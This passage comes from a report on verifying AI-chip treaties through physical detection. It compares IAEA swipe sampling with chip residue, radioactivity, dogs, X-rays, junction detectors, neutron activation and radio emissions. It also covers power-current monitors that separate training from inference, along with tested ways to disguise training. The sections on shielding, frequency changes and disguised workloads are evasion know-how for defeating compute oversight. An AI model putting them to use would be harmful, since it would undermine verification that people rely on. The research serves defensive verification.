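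Iran said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 per cent with centrifuges, so its admitted tests could not account for these particles. Some evidence supported Iran's explanation. Highly enriched particles turned up on imported parts, while parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium. The samples with the highest enrichments also held almost no depleted uranium, although a plant that enriches natural uranium to such levels produces far more depleted uranium than enriched uranium. Other evidence fitted the explanation less well. Many particles contained extra uranium-236, which suggested that the original uranium had been through a reactor. Some results from a country that might have supplied the parts also showed extra uranium-236, but at a different level.

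The agency concluded that the samples tended "on balance" to support Iran's account of much of the contamination. But it had not ruled out secret enrichment or undeclared imports, and it thought some of the particles had not come from the main supplier country.

The United States alleged that Iran had produced the material itself. To check this, the IAEA needed samples from the supplier, which the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation* identified as Pakistan. By early 2005, inspectors had swiped several locations there and were negotiating to sample old centrifuge parts. Later that year, Arab News' *UN Agency Findings Support Iranian Claims on Uranium* cited an unnamed diplomat who confirmed that the findings supported Iran's explanation. In December, the agency also sampled a centrifuge that another country had received from the same supply network. It then accepted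 that most of the highly enriched uranium had probably come from abroad, but still could not explain some of it or any of the low-enriched particles.

### What an emptied data centre would leave behind

The Iranian samples illustrate that an isotopic trace outlasts the material, is hard to remove completely, and can be interpreted from physical law without the owner's help. All three properties have limits. Renovation at Kalaye did not remove the particles, but it prevented inspectors from sampling the equipment in place. The agency found no nuclear material when it swiped the foreign sites where the parts had been stored in the mid-1990s. It suggested that new owners had renovated the sites and that the parts had mostly stayed in their packaging. Physics alone was enough to recognise uranium enriched to 54 per cent as man-made, but finding out who made it required comparison samples from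 another country.

Chips leave far less evidence behind than nuclear material does. The IAEA's method works because even a well-sealed nuclear process releases a little of the material it handles. A centrifuge plant, for example, pumps uranium gas through thousands of pipes and joints. A data centre handles electricity, data and coolant, while the silicon stays sealed inside its packages. Computing moves electrons and gives off heat, but it creates no new isotopes. Years of heavy use do wear out the fine metal wiring in a chip, but an operator who trained a forbidden model could remove that evidence with the servers and then repaint the hall, as Iran repainted its workshop.

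An inspector swiping surfaces in an emptied data centre with a cotton cloth might pick up copper, solder, plastic or dried coolant, but the servers would have left the same traces if they had run a bank's payroll. Nobody appears to have published such a swipe test, so this conclusion is inferred from how chips work. The room may still have heavy power cables and cooling pipes, which would show that it once held a lot of equipment but not which chips.

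### Whether a chip's atoms reveal its factory

An inspector who has a chip can analyse its atoms, but the chip is made of ordinary electronics materials, mostly in their natural isotope ratios. One manufacturing step does sort isotopes by mass. Chipmakers shoot boron into silicon to control how it conducts, and their machines use a magnet to select boron-11. They do this for ordinary chips too, so an unusual boron ratio would not single out an AI chip.

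No one seems to have published a case of tracing a chip to its factory by its elements or isotopes, though a company or an intelligence agency could have done so privately. The nearest published work concerns the materials around the chip. Zeller (2022), in *Characterization and classification of epoxy molding*, analysed 20 of the plastic compounds that encase chips, from four suppliers, to help recognise unknown samples. Moghadam, Beauchemin and Dalpé (2025), in *Laser‐induced breakdown spectroscopy/laser ablation*, used nine elements to distinguish lead-free solders for investigations of home-made bombs. Either method could help identify a batch of plastic or solder, but the supplier may have sold that batch to many electronics firms.

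Isotope ratios might also show which mine a metal came from. In a patent application for Hewlett-Packard, *Determining the Geographic Origin of Metals*, Mazurkiewicz, Ford and Farrar (2014) proposed comparing a metal's isotope ratio with a database of samples from known places. Even if this works, it identifies the origin of the metal, not the chip, and refiners often blend metal from several mines.

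In *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*, Helinski, Cole and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories used electrical measurements to identify which of two factories had made a chip. They designed a test chip with 512 small circuits and had both factories make it. Small manufacturing differences affected how the circuits behaved, and a computer program used that behavior to assign up to 157 of the 159 working chips to the right factory. The method would not help anyone find hidden chips, because the team had to build the circuits into the chip and then connect instruments to it.

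An inspector would learn little about an AI chip even from knowing which factory made it, because TSMC, the main manufacturer, also makes phone processors.

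## What a switched-off AI chip gives off

A chip in a sealed box draws no power, so it produces no heat and no radio noise. It still emits an occasional alpha particle, and the circuit board around it has a faint smell. To learn more without opening the box, an inspector has to use active detection, which means sending in X-rays, radio waves or neutrons. This limitation matters most at borders, because smuggled chips travel switched off.

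### Natural radioactivity

Most rocks contain a little uranium and thorium, and traces remain in the refined metals that go into electronics. The solder causes the most trouble because large processors sit face down on thousands of tiny solder bumps, very close to the transistors. When a uranium or thorium nucleus in a bump decays, it can send an alpha particle into the silicon and knock more than a million electrons loose. This is sometimes enough to change a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Gordon (2015), in *Challenges in Ultra-low Emissivity Alpha Particle Detection*, a presentation from IBM, describes such errors as a major reliability problem in everything from servers to pacemakers, although they don't permanently damage the chip.

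Manufacturers therefore buy specially purified materials. The industry's limit is 2 alpha particles per 1,000 hours from each square centimetre of surface. According to *Contemporary Issues in Ultra-Low Alpha Particle Counting*, the limit applies to materials within 100 micrometres (a tenth of a millimetre) of the transistors, because alpha particles from further away cannot reach them. Honeywell sells three grades of low-alpha solder, with limits of 10, 2 and 1 alpha particles per 1,000 hours. The best solder has improved since 2000, when *Unitive introduces low alpha count flip chip wafer bumping* advertised 10 per 1,000 hours as the lowest rate offered by any independent supplier of solder bumps.

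Purification greatly reduces alpha emission. In Gordon's measurements, a sample of untreated tin emitted 7,895 alpha particles per square centimetre per 1,000 hours, while a sample of purified tin emitted 0.33, about 24,000 times fewer. Chipmakers adopted purification to prevent errors, but it also removed most of the little radioactivity that a chip would otherwise have had.

Suppose that one face of a large chip package measures seven centimetres by seven, and that all of it just meets the limit. Its emission is then

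49 cm² × 0.002 alpha particles per cm² per hour ≈ 0.1 alpha particles per hour

or one every ten hours. A kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium emits about 200 million neutrons per hour, two billion times as many. A sheet of cardboard would also be enough to stop the alpha particles. Meanwhile, at a typical sea-level background, nearly 900 neutrons from outside strike the face of the package every hour.

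The package itself emits almost no neutrons. Gordon equates the alpha limit with about 0.4 parts per billion of uranium in silicon. At that concentration, spontaneous fission in 100 grams of silicon would release roughly one neutron every 60 years.

Even with the bare chip in hand, an inspector would struggle to measure its radioactivity, because at such low levels everything is radioactive, including the counter, according to a project summary from NIST, the American standards agency. Laboratories place the sample inside the counter, sometimes for a week or more. A sample that has been in ordinary air collects the decay products of radon, a radioactive gas, and these can hide the sample's own emission for several days. Gordon reports that when several laboratories measured the same samples, their results differed by more than the limit itself.

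The rest of a server does not have to meet the limit. Gordon measured 143 alpha particles per square centimetre per 1,000 hours from an aluminium disk, about 70 times the limit. An ordinary heat sink may well be more radioactive than the chip beneath it, but a radiation detector outside the server would not register either of them.

### Dogs trained to find electronics

Police forces use dogs to find phones, memory cards and USB drives that suspects have hidden. Criminal Legal News' *Dogs Are Sniffing Out Electronics* reports that the United States has roughly 130 such dogs. Slashdot's *Police Departments Are Training Dogs To Sniff Out Thumb Drives* quotes a Connecticut State Police instructor as saying that only one in 50 dogs tested qualifies, because electronics are much harder to smell than drugs or explosives.

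Handlers usually begin the training with triphenylphosphine oxide (TPPO), which the Connecticut police and a state chemist found by heating storage devices and analysing the vapour. *Investigating Odor Signatures of Electronic Storage Devices* (2025), a conference abstract, describes TPPO as a flame retardant that coats all printed circuit boards. If that is right, the boards in an AI server carry it too.

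It is less clear that the dogs are smelling TPPO. *Feasibility of Canine Detection of Mass Storage Devices* (DeGreeff, Cerreta and Rispoli, 2017) reports an analysis of the air around unheated devices. The analysis found several compounds common to SIM cards, SD cards and USB drives, including styrene, an ingredient of many plastics, but no TPPO. A plausible reason, given in the 2025 abstract, is that TPPO hardly evaporates at room temperature. In the 2025 work, the odour profile depended on which of several sampling methods was used. Trainers move on from pure TPPO to real devices, so the dogs may well learn to recognise other compounds.

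DeGreeff and colleagues concluded from chemistry, without a trial with dogs, that dogs could find storage devices with few false alerts. Three years later, Frank and Furton (2020), in *The Detection of Volatile Organic Compounds (VOCs) Released From Mass Storage Devices*, wrote that scientists had done little to validate the practice. Some trainers used whole phones, and others used only a part, such as the lithium battery. No published trial appears to give hit and false-alert rates for electronics dogs.

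The available figures come from handlers. A Seattle detective told Criminal Legal News that her dog finds devices that investigators had missed about 30 per cent of the time. *NCIS Adds Three New Noses to the ESD K9 Program* (Caskey, 2025) describes how the US Navy's criminal investigators check for the same effect. Agents first remove every device they can find, and then a dog searches the room for any they missed. This is a sensible measure of the dog's usefulness, but it doesn't count devices that both the agents and the dog miss, and Caskey gives no results.

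Researchers have tested explosives dogs more rigorously than electronics dogs. *Explosive detection canines in the field* reports blind trials with 56 teams of dogs and handlers in three regions of the United States. The region with the most false alerts had a rate of 15 per cent in realistic searches and 13 per cent in a standard certification test. Taped boxes were harder for the dogs than boxes that were only folded shut, and anti-static bags were among the distractors that caused the most false alerts. Chips usually travel in taped boxes and anti-static bags. Electronics dogs have different training, so their results could be better or worse.

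Nobody seems to have published a test of a detection dog with an AI server. A dog could probably find a server in a barn or a lorry full of furniture, but in an office it would find many other electronics first, and its training would not help it distinguish an H100 from a printer. Caskey notes that because possessing electronics is not a crime, investigators cannot use a dog's alert to justify a search, as they can with drugs or explosives. They need legal authority before the dog goes in.

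### X-ray imaging of cargo

An X-ray machine sends photons through an object and records how many reach a detector on the other side. For photons of one energy, the share that gets through a material is

e^(−μx)

where x is the thickness and μ depends on the material's density, its elements and the energy of the photons. Copper and steel have a much higher μ than cardboard or plastic. In the image of a boxed server, the heat sinks and power supplies therefore stand out clearly, while the packaging almost disappears. The object has to fit between the source and the detector, so the range is the width of the machine. That means less than a metre for luggage and a few metres for a lorry.

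Hong Kong's customs service regularly finds computer parts this way. Hong Kong Customs (2024) reported that officers noticed irregularities in the X-ray image of a car boot and found 596 processors in false compartments. On one day in November 2025, officers saw irregularities in the images of two cars, which held 1,386 processors and 1,700 solid-state drives under the cargo floor and inside the central console (Hong Kong Customs, 2025). All the processors were CPUs, the general-purpose kind found in ordinary computers.

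Graphics cards are more similar to AI chips. Club386's *Chinese customs stops smuggling attempt of 44 GPUs* describes how a passenger's luggage produced an abnormal image at Shanghai's Pudong airport. Officers opened it and found 44 second-hand graphics cards in cardboard boxes.

The Standard's *Customs busts smuggling case involving an ocean going vessel* describes a larger case, in which a ship was about to leave Hong Kong for Malaysia with a declared cargo of aluminium. X-ray images showed a mixture of goods and, deep inside a container, shadows whose density and structure did not match aluminium. Investigators could tell from the images that the declaration was false, and they identified the computers, processors and circuit boards by opening the container.

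Smugglers of AI servers have used declarations that are harder to disprove with an image. In June 2026, Malaysian officers seized 72 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The shipping documents listed them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October, officers at the same airport seized another 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million and listed as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) adds that customs linked this shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts.

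An AI server is made of computer components, so an X-ray image showing circuit boards, fans and heat sinks would have matched the papers. An officer would have had to recognise the type of server to expose the lie. Fortune attributes the October seizure to "an inspection" and does not mention X-rays. No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to credit an X-ray image with revealing smuggled AI chips.

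With a sharper X-ray image and a reference image to compare it with, an officer could probably identify an H100 board. Electronics factories X-ray finished boards sharply enough to check the solder joints under the chips, and each joint is well under a millimetre across. At that resolution, an H100 would show a large processor with stacks of memory on both sides, a layout that phones and most gaming cards don't have. But factories image one board at a time at close range. Cargo scanners produce coarser images, and in a pallet of servers each board lies behind metal cases, heat sinks and other boards. An officer might recognise a server with eight large heat sinks without being able to tell which chips are under them. A smuggler could also ship the boards without their heat sinks or mix them with other electronics.

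### Nonlinear junction detectors

Security teams search rooms for hidden microphones with an instrument that detects semiconductors even when they have no power. It transmits radio waves at one frequency and receives at two and three times that frequency.

The method depends on how current flows through a junction between two different materials. In a copper wire, doubling the voltage doubles the current. In a diode or transistor, it does not. For small voltages, the current through such a junction is roughly

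I = aV + bV² + cV³

where a, b and c are constants. The incoming radio wave applies a voltage V = A cos(ωt), in which A is its strength and ω is proportional to its frequency. Squaring this gives

bV² = (bA²/2) × (1 + cos 2ωt)

so part of the current oscillates at twice the original frequency. The cubed term likewise adds a part at three times the frequency. The wires and circuit-board traces connected to the junction act as small antennas and radiate these harmonics. Wood, plastic and clean metal reflect the original frequency but produce almost no harmonics.

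False alarms still occur because some junctions form by accident. The patent *Pulse transmitting non-linear junction detector* notes that such junctions occur naturally in rock and building material. Rusty nails and other corroded metal can produce them too. A semiconductor usually returns more of the second harmonic and corroded metal more of the third, so many instruments compare the two.

Microwaves & RF's *Harmonic Radars Search for Hidden Devices* describes a portable instrument from Turkey's scientific research council. It transmits about 1.6 watts at around 2 gigahertz and receives at 3.9 to 6.15 gigahertz, which covers both harmonics. It can detect signals as weak as about 50 million-billionths of a watt. With that sensitivity, it detected a semiconductor target 1.85 centimetres square from a little over half a metre away. It could also tell semiconductors from corroded metal. Tech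 Briefs' *Remote Detection of Electronic Devices* puts the maximum range of the existing technology at about 2 metres and the typical range at 15 to 30 centimetres.

The short range follows from the squared term. The radio power that reaches the junction falls with the square of the distance, r. The second harmonic is proportional to the square of that power, so it falls with r⁴. It then spreads out on its way back, which adds another factor of r²:

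received signal ∝ P² / r⁶

where P is the transmitted power. Doubling the distance leaves a sixty-fourth of the signal, and making up for the loss takes eight times the power. To search from 200 metres instead of 2, an operator would need a million times the power. With the Turkish instrument as a starting point, that is more than a megawatt.

Radio waves at these frequencies do not pass through a steel shipping container. A server's case blocks most of them, although some leak in through vents and cable openings. Many anti-static bags contain a thin metal layer that would also weaken the signal.

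An H100 returns a weaker signal than its roughly 80 billion transistors would suggest. Tech Briefs explains that energy enters and leaves a device along many paths, through the wires and traces that link its junctions. The strength of the returned signal depends on the board's layout and its orientation to the antenna. A cheap radio with a long exposed wire could easily return a stronger signal than an AI chip under a copper heat sink. In principle, an operator could measure a board from many angles and compare the pattern with a known one, but this would require an unobstructed view of the board, which would already allow the operator to inspect it by eye.

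### Neutron activation

Neutrons pass through metal more easily than radio waves do, and they can reveal which elements an object contains. When a nucleus absorbs a neutron, it gives off gamma rays at energies characteristic of that element. Some nuclei also become radioactive. For example, copper-63 turns into copper-64, which has a half-life of about 13 hours, and gold-197 turns into gold-198, which has a half-life of 2.7 days and emits a gamma ray at 0.412 MeV. An analyst can identify these isotopes from the peaks in a gamma-ray spectrum, as with plutonium.

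The spectrum of an AI server would show copper, aluminium, iron, tin and silicon, with a little gold from the electrical contacts. An ordinary web server contains the same elements in much the same proportions, as does a games console on a smaller scale, so the spectrum would not single out the AI server.

Detecting a chip by irradiating it with neutrons would work only at short range, because the signal falls with the fourth power of the distance, as in the active detection of warheads. Chips also contain no fissile nuclei to split and release more neutrons. A copper nucleus that absorbs a neutron gives off only gamma rays, which a detector must distinguish from a much stronger background. Laboratories get good results by placing small samples inside a reactor or next to a neutron source.

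Owners would have reason to object, too. Neutrons leave the cargo slightly radioactive, and a large enough dose damages electronics permanently.

### What each method can reveal

| Method | What goes in | What comes back | Range | What an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation counter | Nothing | About one alpha particle in ten hours | Contact with the bare chip | Nothing useful |
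| Trained dog | Nothing | Vapour from boards and plastics | Close to the hiding place; no published figure | Electronics are present |
| X-ray imaging | High-energy photons | A shadow image | The width of the machine | Electronics are present; possibly the type of board, if the image is sharp enough |
| Nonlinear junction detector | Radio waves | Harmonics of the original frequency | Usually 15–30 cm, at most about 2 m | Semiconductors are present |
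| Neutron activation | Neutrons | Gamma rays | Probably a few metres at most | Which elements are present |

X-ray imaging is the only one of these methods with a realistic chance of telling an AI board from other electronics in a closed box, and it is the one customs services already use on a large scale. Officers still have to decide which vehicles and containers to scan. In the 2024 case, Hong Kong's officers chose the car through a "risk assessment" before they X-rayed it. They used the same procedure in July 2026, when they stopped a car with about 225,000 electronic chips in the boot (Hong Kong Customs, 2026). Those chips were worth less than HK$30 each, so they were certainly not AI chips, which sell for tens of thousands of US dollars.

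## What a running AI chip gives off

An inspector can measure much more once an AI chip is switched on. The currents in and around the chip produce radio waves and magnetic fields, its fans make noise, and nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, which matters mainly at the scale of a building. The radio waves are the closest counterpart to plutonium's neutrons because they travel outwards on their own and pass through many walls, but they stop when the chip is switched off.

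### Where the radio waves come from

An electric current produces a magnetic field, and a changing current also emits electromagnetic waves. *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2019) explains that electronic devices therefore emit at frequencies their makers never intended. Regulators such as the US Federal Communications Commission limit these emissions because they can interfere with radio communication. Manufacturers try to minimise them but cannot eliminate them.

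The transistors in a processor switch in time with a clock, an electrical signal that rises and falls one or two billion times a second. Each transistor's current is tiny and flows around a loop far smaller than the signal's wavelength, so it radiates very little. Circuits that carry larger currents or run over longer distances radiate more. A voltage regulator, for example, switches large currents on and off at a regular rate to lower the supply to the roughly one volt that a chip needs. The memory has its own clocks, which on a graphics card drive signals along the circuit board. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger radiation at the memory's frequency than at the processor's on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card.

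A clock emits at a nearly constant frequency, like a radio station, and the chip's work changes the strength of the wave, as music does in an AM broadcast. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, a paper from February 2026, write this as

emitted signal = clock wave × memory activity

with both factors varying over time. A receiver can therefore learn something from the frequency, which depends on the hardware and its settings, and something else from the rise and fall in strength, which depends on what the chip is doing.

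Many clock signals would exceed the legal limit if they stayed at a single frequency. Manufacturers therefore vary the clock's frequency slightly, about 30,000 times a second, which spreads its energy over several megahertz. This lowers the peak that a regulator measures but removes little of the total energy, so a receiver that covers the whole range can still collect it.

### Near field and far field

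Close to a small loop of changing current, the magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves an eighth of the field. Further out, the radiated wave dominates, and its strength only halves when the distance doubles. The transition happens at roughly the wavelength divided by 2π. Horvath and colleagues measured at 2.565 gigahertz, where the wavelength is about 12 centimetres, so the wave dominates beyond about 2 centimetres from the source. A voltage regulator that switches a million times a second produces fields with a wavelength of 300 metres, which puts the transition at about 48 metres. An instrument in the same building is therefore still in the region where the field falls steeply.

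Engineers use a different boundary for sources that are large compared with the wavelength. It marks where the pattern of the radiation settles into its final shape:

R = 2D² / λ

where D is the size of the source and λ the wavelength. Horvath and colleagues put in 2.5 centimetres for the silicon chip and got a boundary of about one centimetre. They caution that the chip itself may not be what radiates. If the whole 30-centimetre card did, the boundary would be about 1.5 metres, further than either of their antenna positions. Their results still show that a wave leaves the card, but the signal may not yet have been falling in the simple way that the formula for long distances assumes.

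### How far away researchers have received the signal

Four groups have published measurements taken at a distance, all to study eavesdropping, in which a spy in the next room learns what someone's graphics card is doing. In 2022, *Graphics Peeping Unit* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues) tested ordinary desktop computers, and *CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues) followed with a card running a neural network. Xiao and colleagues, and separately Horvath and colleagues, extended the work to newer cards in 2026.

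| Study | Hardware | Distance from the antenna | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Six Nvidia and AMD desktop cards | Up to 6 m | Computer cases; plaster and concrete walls, tested at 1 m |
| Liang and colleagues | Nvidia RTX 2080 | 2 m | None, or a 16 cm drywall partition |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five Nvidia desktop cards | Up to 6 m | None, or a wall between two rooms |
| Horvath and colleagues | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 25 cm and 100 cm | None at 25 cm, glass at 100 cm |

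Zhan and colleagues used a directional antenna and a software-defined radio, a receiver that a computer can tune to almost any frequency. Their six-metre figure is the length of their office space, so the signal may well have carried further. When the computer had a translucent side panel, they picked up every card from more than three metres away in almost every direction. An all-metal case weakened the signal on some sides, but they could still receive it from three metres or more on many others.

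They measured the effect of walls in decibels, a scale on which each loss of 20 decibels cuts the field to a tenth. A plaster wall weakened the field by at most 1.32 decibels, leaving at least 86 per cent of it. A concrete wall about 15 centimetres thick weakened it by 4.28 to 8.64 decibels, depending on the card, leaving between 61 and 37 per cent.

Zhan and colleagues used the signals from one of the Nvidia cards, picked up from six metres away, to identify which of 50 websites a user had opened. They were right 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. They could also detect when someone pressed a key, but not which key.

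The results with neural networks are more relevant to finding AI chips. Liang and colleagues saw clear peaks around 1.7 gigahertz when the RTX 2080 was running a network, and none when the computer was idle. Even through the partition, they could recognise most of the network's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. They could not recover its parameters, the learned numbers that make a trained model valuable, and the pattern became too faint to use when the input images were very small. They describe the work as preliminary.

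Xiao and colleagues identified layers in 260 networks new to their system with an average accuracy of 97.6 per cent. Their receiver fits in a backpack, but by default it stood one metre from the computer, so the average is weak evidence of how well it works at six metres. Horvath and colleagues could count the tokens (word fragments) that a small language model produced on the RTX 4090 and tell when the card was handling a larger batch of requests. They also found faint traces of the model's parameters from a metre away, but they needed two million recordings and consider exploiting the traces at that distance impractical for now.

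These experiments were harder than simple detection in one way, because working out what a card is doing takes a cleaner signal than noticing that it is on. They were easier in other ways, because the researchers knew where the computer was and which frequency to listen to, and most had a similar card to practise on. None of the groups searched a building for a card in an unknown location.

### Whether the frequency identifies the chip

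Zhan and colleagues suggest that an eavesdropper could identify which card someone is using from its memory-clock frequencies. An inspector recognises plutonium-239 from its gamma-ray energies in a similar way, but more reliably. The six cards had only five different sets of frequencies because two AMD models shared one. All three Nvidia cards also shared their two lowest frequencies, 405 and 810 megahertz.

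The owner can change the frequencies, too. Software normally raises and lowers a card's clock speeds to save power, but a user can override it with a setting in the driver. The card would still emit a signal. When Zhan and colleagues fixed an Nvidia card at its highest level, a new emission appeared at another frequency, and its strength followed the memory traffic. Unlike an owner of plutonium, then, a card's owner could cause an inspector with a list of expected frequencies to check the wrong ones.

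### Estimating the range

Since no one has measured how far the signal from an AI cluster carries, a rough calculation has to do. The legal emission limit is a convenient starting point because manufacturers test their equipment against it. For commercial digital equipment in the United States, the limit above 960 megahertz is 300 microvolts per metre at a distance of 10 metres. Suppose that every chip emits exactly this much and that the field falls in proportion to distance. At r metres it is then

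E = 300 × (10 / r) microvolts per metre

Several chips produce a stronger field, but not in proportion to their number. Each has its own clock, so at any moment some waves arrive at a peak while others arrive at a trough. On average the powers add up, and since power is proportional to the square of the field, the combined field of N chips grows with the square root of N:

E = 300 × √N × (10 / r) microvolts per metre

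The signal has to compete with the background. Everything at room temperature gives off weak radio noise. At 1 gigahertz, in a channel one megahertz wide, a simple antenna picks up the equivalent of about 15 microvolts per metre, and the receiver adds noise of its own. A reasonable figure for a quiet place is therefore 30 microvolts per metre. For a noisy place, take 300, which one other commercial device could legally produce from 10 metres away. If b is the background, signal and background are equal at

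r = 10 × (300 / b) × √N metres

Racks and buildings weaken the signal further. The legal limit applies to complete equipment, so it already allows for the server's metal case. If the surrounding racks reduce the signal by 20 decibels and the outer walls by another 20, the field falls to a hundredth of its strength, which divides the range by 100. The concrete walls in the experiments reduced the signal by less than 10 decibels, but a data centre may have steel cladding or much thicker reinforced concrete.

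| Chips running | Open air, quiet | Open air, noisy | Behind racks and walls, quiet | Behind racks and walls, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m | 10 m | 1 m | 0.1 m |
| 16 | 400 m | 40 m | 4 m | 0.4 m |
| 1,000 | 3.2 km | 320 m | 32 m | 3.2 m |
| 10,000 | 10 km | 1 km | 100 m | 10 m |

The estimated detection range for sixteen chips is anywhere from 40 centimetres to 400 metres. If the chips were H100s, sixteen would be the largest cluster that could go unregistered under the MIRI draft treaty. The surroundings affect the range far more than the number of chips does. If the range is shorter than the distance from the chips to the outer wall, an inspector outside the building would detect nothing at this level. The longest ranges assume a clear line of sight, which hills and other buildings would usually block.

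In a quiet open place, a single running chip can be detected from 100 metres away, compared with about 25 metres for the plutonium warhead in the 1990 calculations. In a noisy place, the chip's detection range falls to 10 metres. Detection is therefore difficult mainly because many other things emit the same kind of wave and the owner can block the signal or turn it off, rather than because chips emit too little.

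### How far the estimate could be wrong

Some of the assumptions favour detection. The limit applies to a whole server, so if a server holds eight chips, each can contribute only about 106 microvolts per metre, and the ranges shrink by almost two-thirds. Manufacturers also usually leave a margin below the limit. In cities, many frequencies carry phone, television or Wi-Fi signals that are far stronger than the noise assumed here. Zhan and colleagues had to deal with television broadcasts close to one of the frequencies they needed, and Xiao and colleagues tuned their receiver to avoid Wi-Fi.

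Other assumptions understate what an intelligence agency could do. A large dish that gathers 100 times as much power as a simple antenna would extend the range tenfold, provided that the noise comes evenly from all directions. Measuring for longer helps as well, for the same reason as it does with neutrons. If B is the width of the channel in hertz and t the measuring time in seconds, and the signal has to exceed the typical fluctuation fivefold, the range increases by a factor of

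(B t)^(1/4) / √5

For a one-megahertz channel and a one-minute measurement, the factor is about 39. At that distance, however, the signal's power would be less than a thousandth of the background's. The background would have to stay constant to that precision throughout the measurement, and a passing phone would ruin it. Radio noise varies much more than the neutron background, so an inspector would rarely get the full benefit of measuring for longer.

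Shielding is the easiest way for an owner to hide the signal. Specialist companies sell shielded rooms that reduce it by 80 decibels or more, which would cut the 10-kilometre detection range for 10,000 chips to about a metre. The shielding has to be done carefully, however. When Zhan and colleagues taped shielding fabric to a computer case, the signal became much harder to use, but they could still follow it with better processing. A data centre also needs openings for air, power and data, and each has to have a filter or a metal grille that blocks radio waves. Horvath and colleagues think metal shielding would solve the problem of leakage at a distance. A thin metal sheet is enough to block radio waves at these frequencies, whereas stopping neutrons and gamma rays takes thick, heavy shielding.

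Even a strong signal would leave the inspector unsure of its source. The American limit for household equipment is equivalent to 150 microvolts per metre at 10 metres, half the commercial limit. Sixty-four household devices at their limit would therefore produce the same total field as the 16 chips in the table. An inspector driving past might get similar readings from an apartment building and a small AI cluster.

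### From desktop cards to data-centre racks

*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) reviews physical attacks on graphics processors and separates those that need contact from those that work at a distance. Its two examples of attacks that work at a distance are the 2022 experiments on desktop cards. The two 2026 studies also used desktop cards, so the four studies cover about a dozen consumer models and no data-centre chip. No published study appears to have measured the radio emission of an AI server rack from across a room or from outside the building.

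There are good reasons to doubt that the desktop results apply to the H100 or H200. On a desktop card, the memory chips sit around the processor, and the signals between them cross several centimetres of circuit board. In an H100 or H200, the memory sits in the same package as the processor, only millimetres away. The strongest source in the desktop experiments might therefore be much weaker in these chips. Other parts, such as the larger voltage regulators or the fast links between chips, could make up for the difference.

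A rack also holds dozens of similar chips close together. Zhan and colleagues could separate the signals of two similar cards because their clocks ran at slightly different rates. Separating the signals of thousands of clocks crowded into the same few megahertz would be far harder. But the chips in a large training run calculate and exchange results in step, so their emissions might rise and fall together, unlike those of a thousand unrelated office computers, although nobody seems to have tested this from a distance.

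*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia H200 NVL, a data-centre chip on a plug-in card. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the card's power cable and recorded the magnetic field of the changing current. They got an excellent signal, but from a distance of almost zero.

### Magnetic fields and sound

A simple calculation shows why the probe has to be so close. A chip that draws 600 watts at 12 volts takes a current of 50 amperes. The current flows in through one set of wires and back through another, and the two magnetic fields largely cancel. If the wires lie five millimetres apart, the remaining field at r metres is about

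B = 50 / r² nanotesla

The magnetic field is 50 nanotesla at one metre, a thousandth of the Earth's. At 10 metres it is half a nanotesla, which the fields from mains wiring, lifts and passing cars would easily mask. The part of the field that varies with the chip's work is even smaller.

At very short range, the same field reveals a lot about the network that a graphics processor is running. Maia, Xiao and colleagues studied this in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* and, according to Wang and Oswald, recovered the full structure of 64 networks with a sensor on the power cable. Xiao and colleagues turned to radio waves because such sensors have to sit within millimetres of the cable.

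Sound is even less specific. Most of a server's noise comes from its fans, and a fan sounds the same whether it cools an AI chip or a web server. Some electrical components also hum or whine as the current through them changes, but the fans in a server hall would mask this at any distance. A loud building may well contain cooling equipment, which cold stores also have. Liquid-cooled servers also need fewer fans.

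### Sensors that the owner allows

Some of these problems disappear if the owner lets inspectors install a sensor. The inspectors then know the chip's location and model, and they can measure from so close that the background hardly matters.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made an early proposal of this kind for machines such as military drones. After inspecting a drone and confirming, for example, that no AI controls its weapons, inspectors would attach a sensor for its radio emissions. The sensor would first learn the patterns that the approved software produces. If it later detected an unfamiliar pattern, it would alert the inspectors, who could inspect the drone again.

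Mittelsteadt sees an advantage in how little the emissions reveal. A complex machine runs many programs at once, so an outsider could not reconstruct its secret software from its emissions but could still detect a change in that software. He cites research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which such monitoring detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. That is encouraging, but the owner of an infected device usually wants the malware found, while a state that breaks an agreement would try to make its forbidden software look normal. Mittelsteadt also notes that circuits emit differently as they wear out, power lines and radar jammers interfere, and a system that keeps learning may change its own pattern. He argues that even an uncertain alarm would be useful if it led to another inspection.

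The recent work on the H200 applies much the same idea to AI chips, measuring the supply current instead of radio waves. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other states, such as ordinary calculations and an idle chip. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models that were new to it. Training stands out because the current drops briefly each time the chip updates the model's parameters.

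They also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from examples of the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth disguise trains only a small part of the model and hides the updates among ordinary inference. The software caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and an extra test for the brief drop in current raised that to at least 98 per cent.

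Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, came closer to Mittelsteadt's design. His system learned only what the permitted work looked like on one H200 and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 short bursts of training hidden in recordings of declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. These results are strong, but they come from a single chip and a small model with 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who tailors the disguise to this detector.

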